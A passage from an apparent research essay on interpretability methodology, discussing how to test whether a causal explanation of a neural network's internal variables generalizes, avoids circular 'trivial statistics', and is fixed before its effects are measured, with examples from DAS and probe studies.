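How much such a test can reveal depends on what is new about the inputs. The flexible maps that aligned random networks worked on held-out sentences but failed on sentences with names absent from training. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names, which only new names could reveal. For the two equal variables, the useful new inputs are those on which they differ.

No finite set of inputs can settle the question by itself. Another commenter on the puzzle pointed out that, for any explanation that works on a given set of inputs, one can construct a network that behaves identically on that set but violates the explanation on the next input. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how networks generalize, and they should state that assumption.

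Researchers can also look for the limits of an explanation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tests swaps between many pairs of inputs and links two inputs if the swap works in both directions. It then searches for clusters of linked inputs, which separates the inputs that an explanation covers from those that it doesn't. But saying that an explanation applies to the inputs on which it works is circular, like another dormitive virtue. The clusters are useful if researchers can say what their members have in common and predict which cluster a new input will belong to.

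The trivial statistic passes every test on new inputs, as long as the researcher computes it by running the network. It is much worse at predicting new behaviors. If S is defined as the model's choice between two activities, S doesn't predict which activity the model would rather avoid or how it would justify its choice. The edited sign in the quaternion task did much better, because a single change to it correctly predicted different results for different moves.

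### Fixing the statistic before measuring its effects

A trivial statistic depends on the effects it is supposed to explain, so another safeguard is to choose the statistic before measuring those effects. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) followed this procedure, using a version of DAS to look for a carry variable in two versions of a language model. The researchers compared three training runs on one set of problems, froze the best edit, and tested it on another set. The edit produced exactly the predicted answer in only 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. The rates on the first set had been similarly low (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting does not explain the result. Because the edit was frozen, the researchers could not adjust it to make the test results support the hypothesis.

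When S is defined matters less than what its definition uses. If S is defined as "whatever the model is about to output", it is trivial even if the definition was written before any experiment was run. A probe trained on the model's own answers has a similar flaw. A probe for birth year avoids it because the labels come from facts about people rather than from the model's predictions.

This also counts in favor of Anthropic's emotion experiment. The "blissful" vector came from stories, so nothing in its definition guaranteed an effect on choices between activities. But a variable defined independently of the effect can still be one that only correlates with the cause. If activities with a high "blissful" readout also tended to be harmless, the model might be responding to harmlessness. The researchers could check by adding activities on which the two differ, such as pleasant but harmful ones,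 and seeing which readout better predicts the model's choices.
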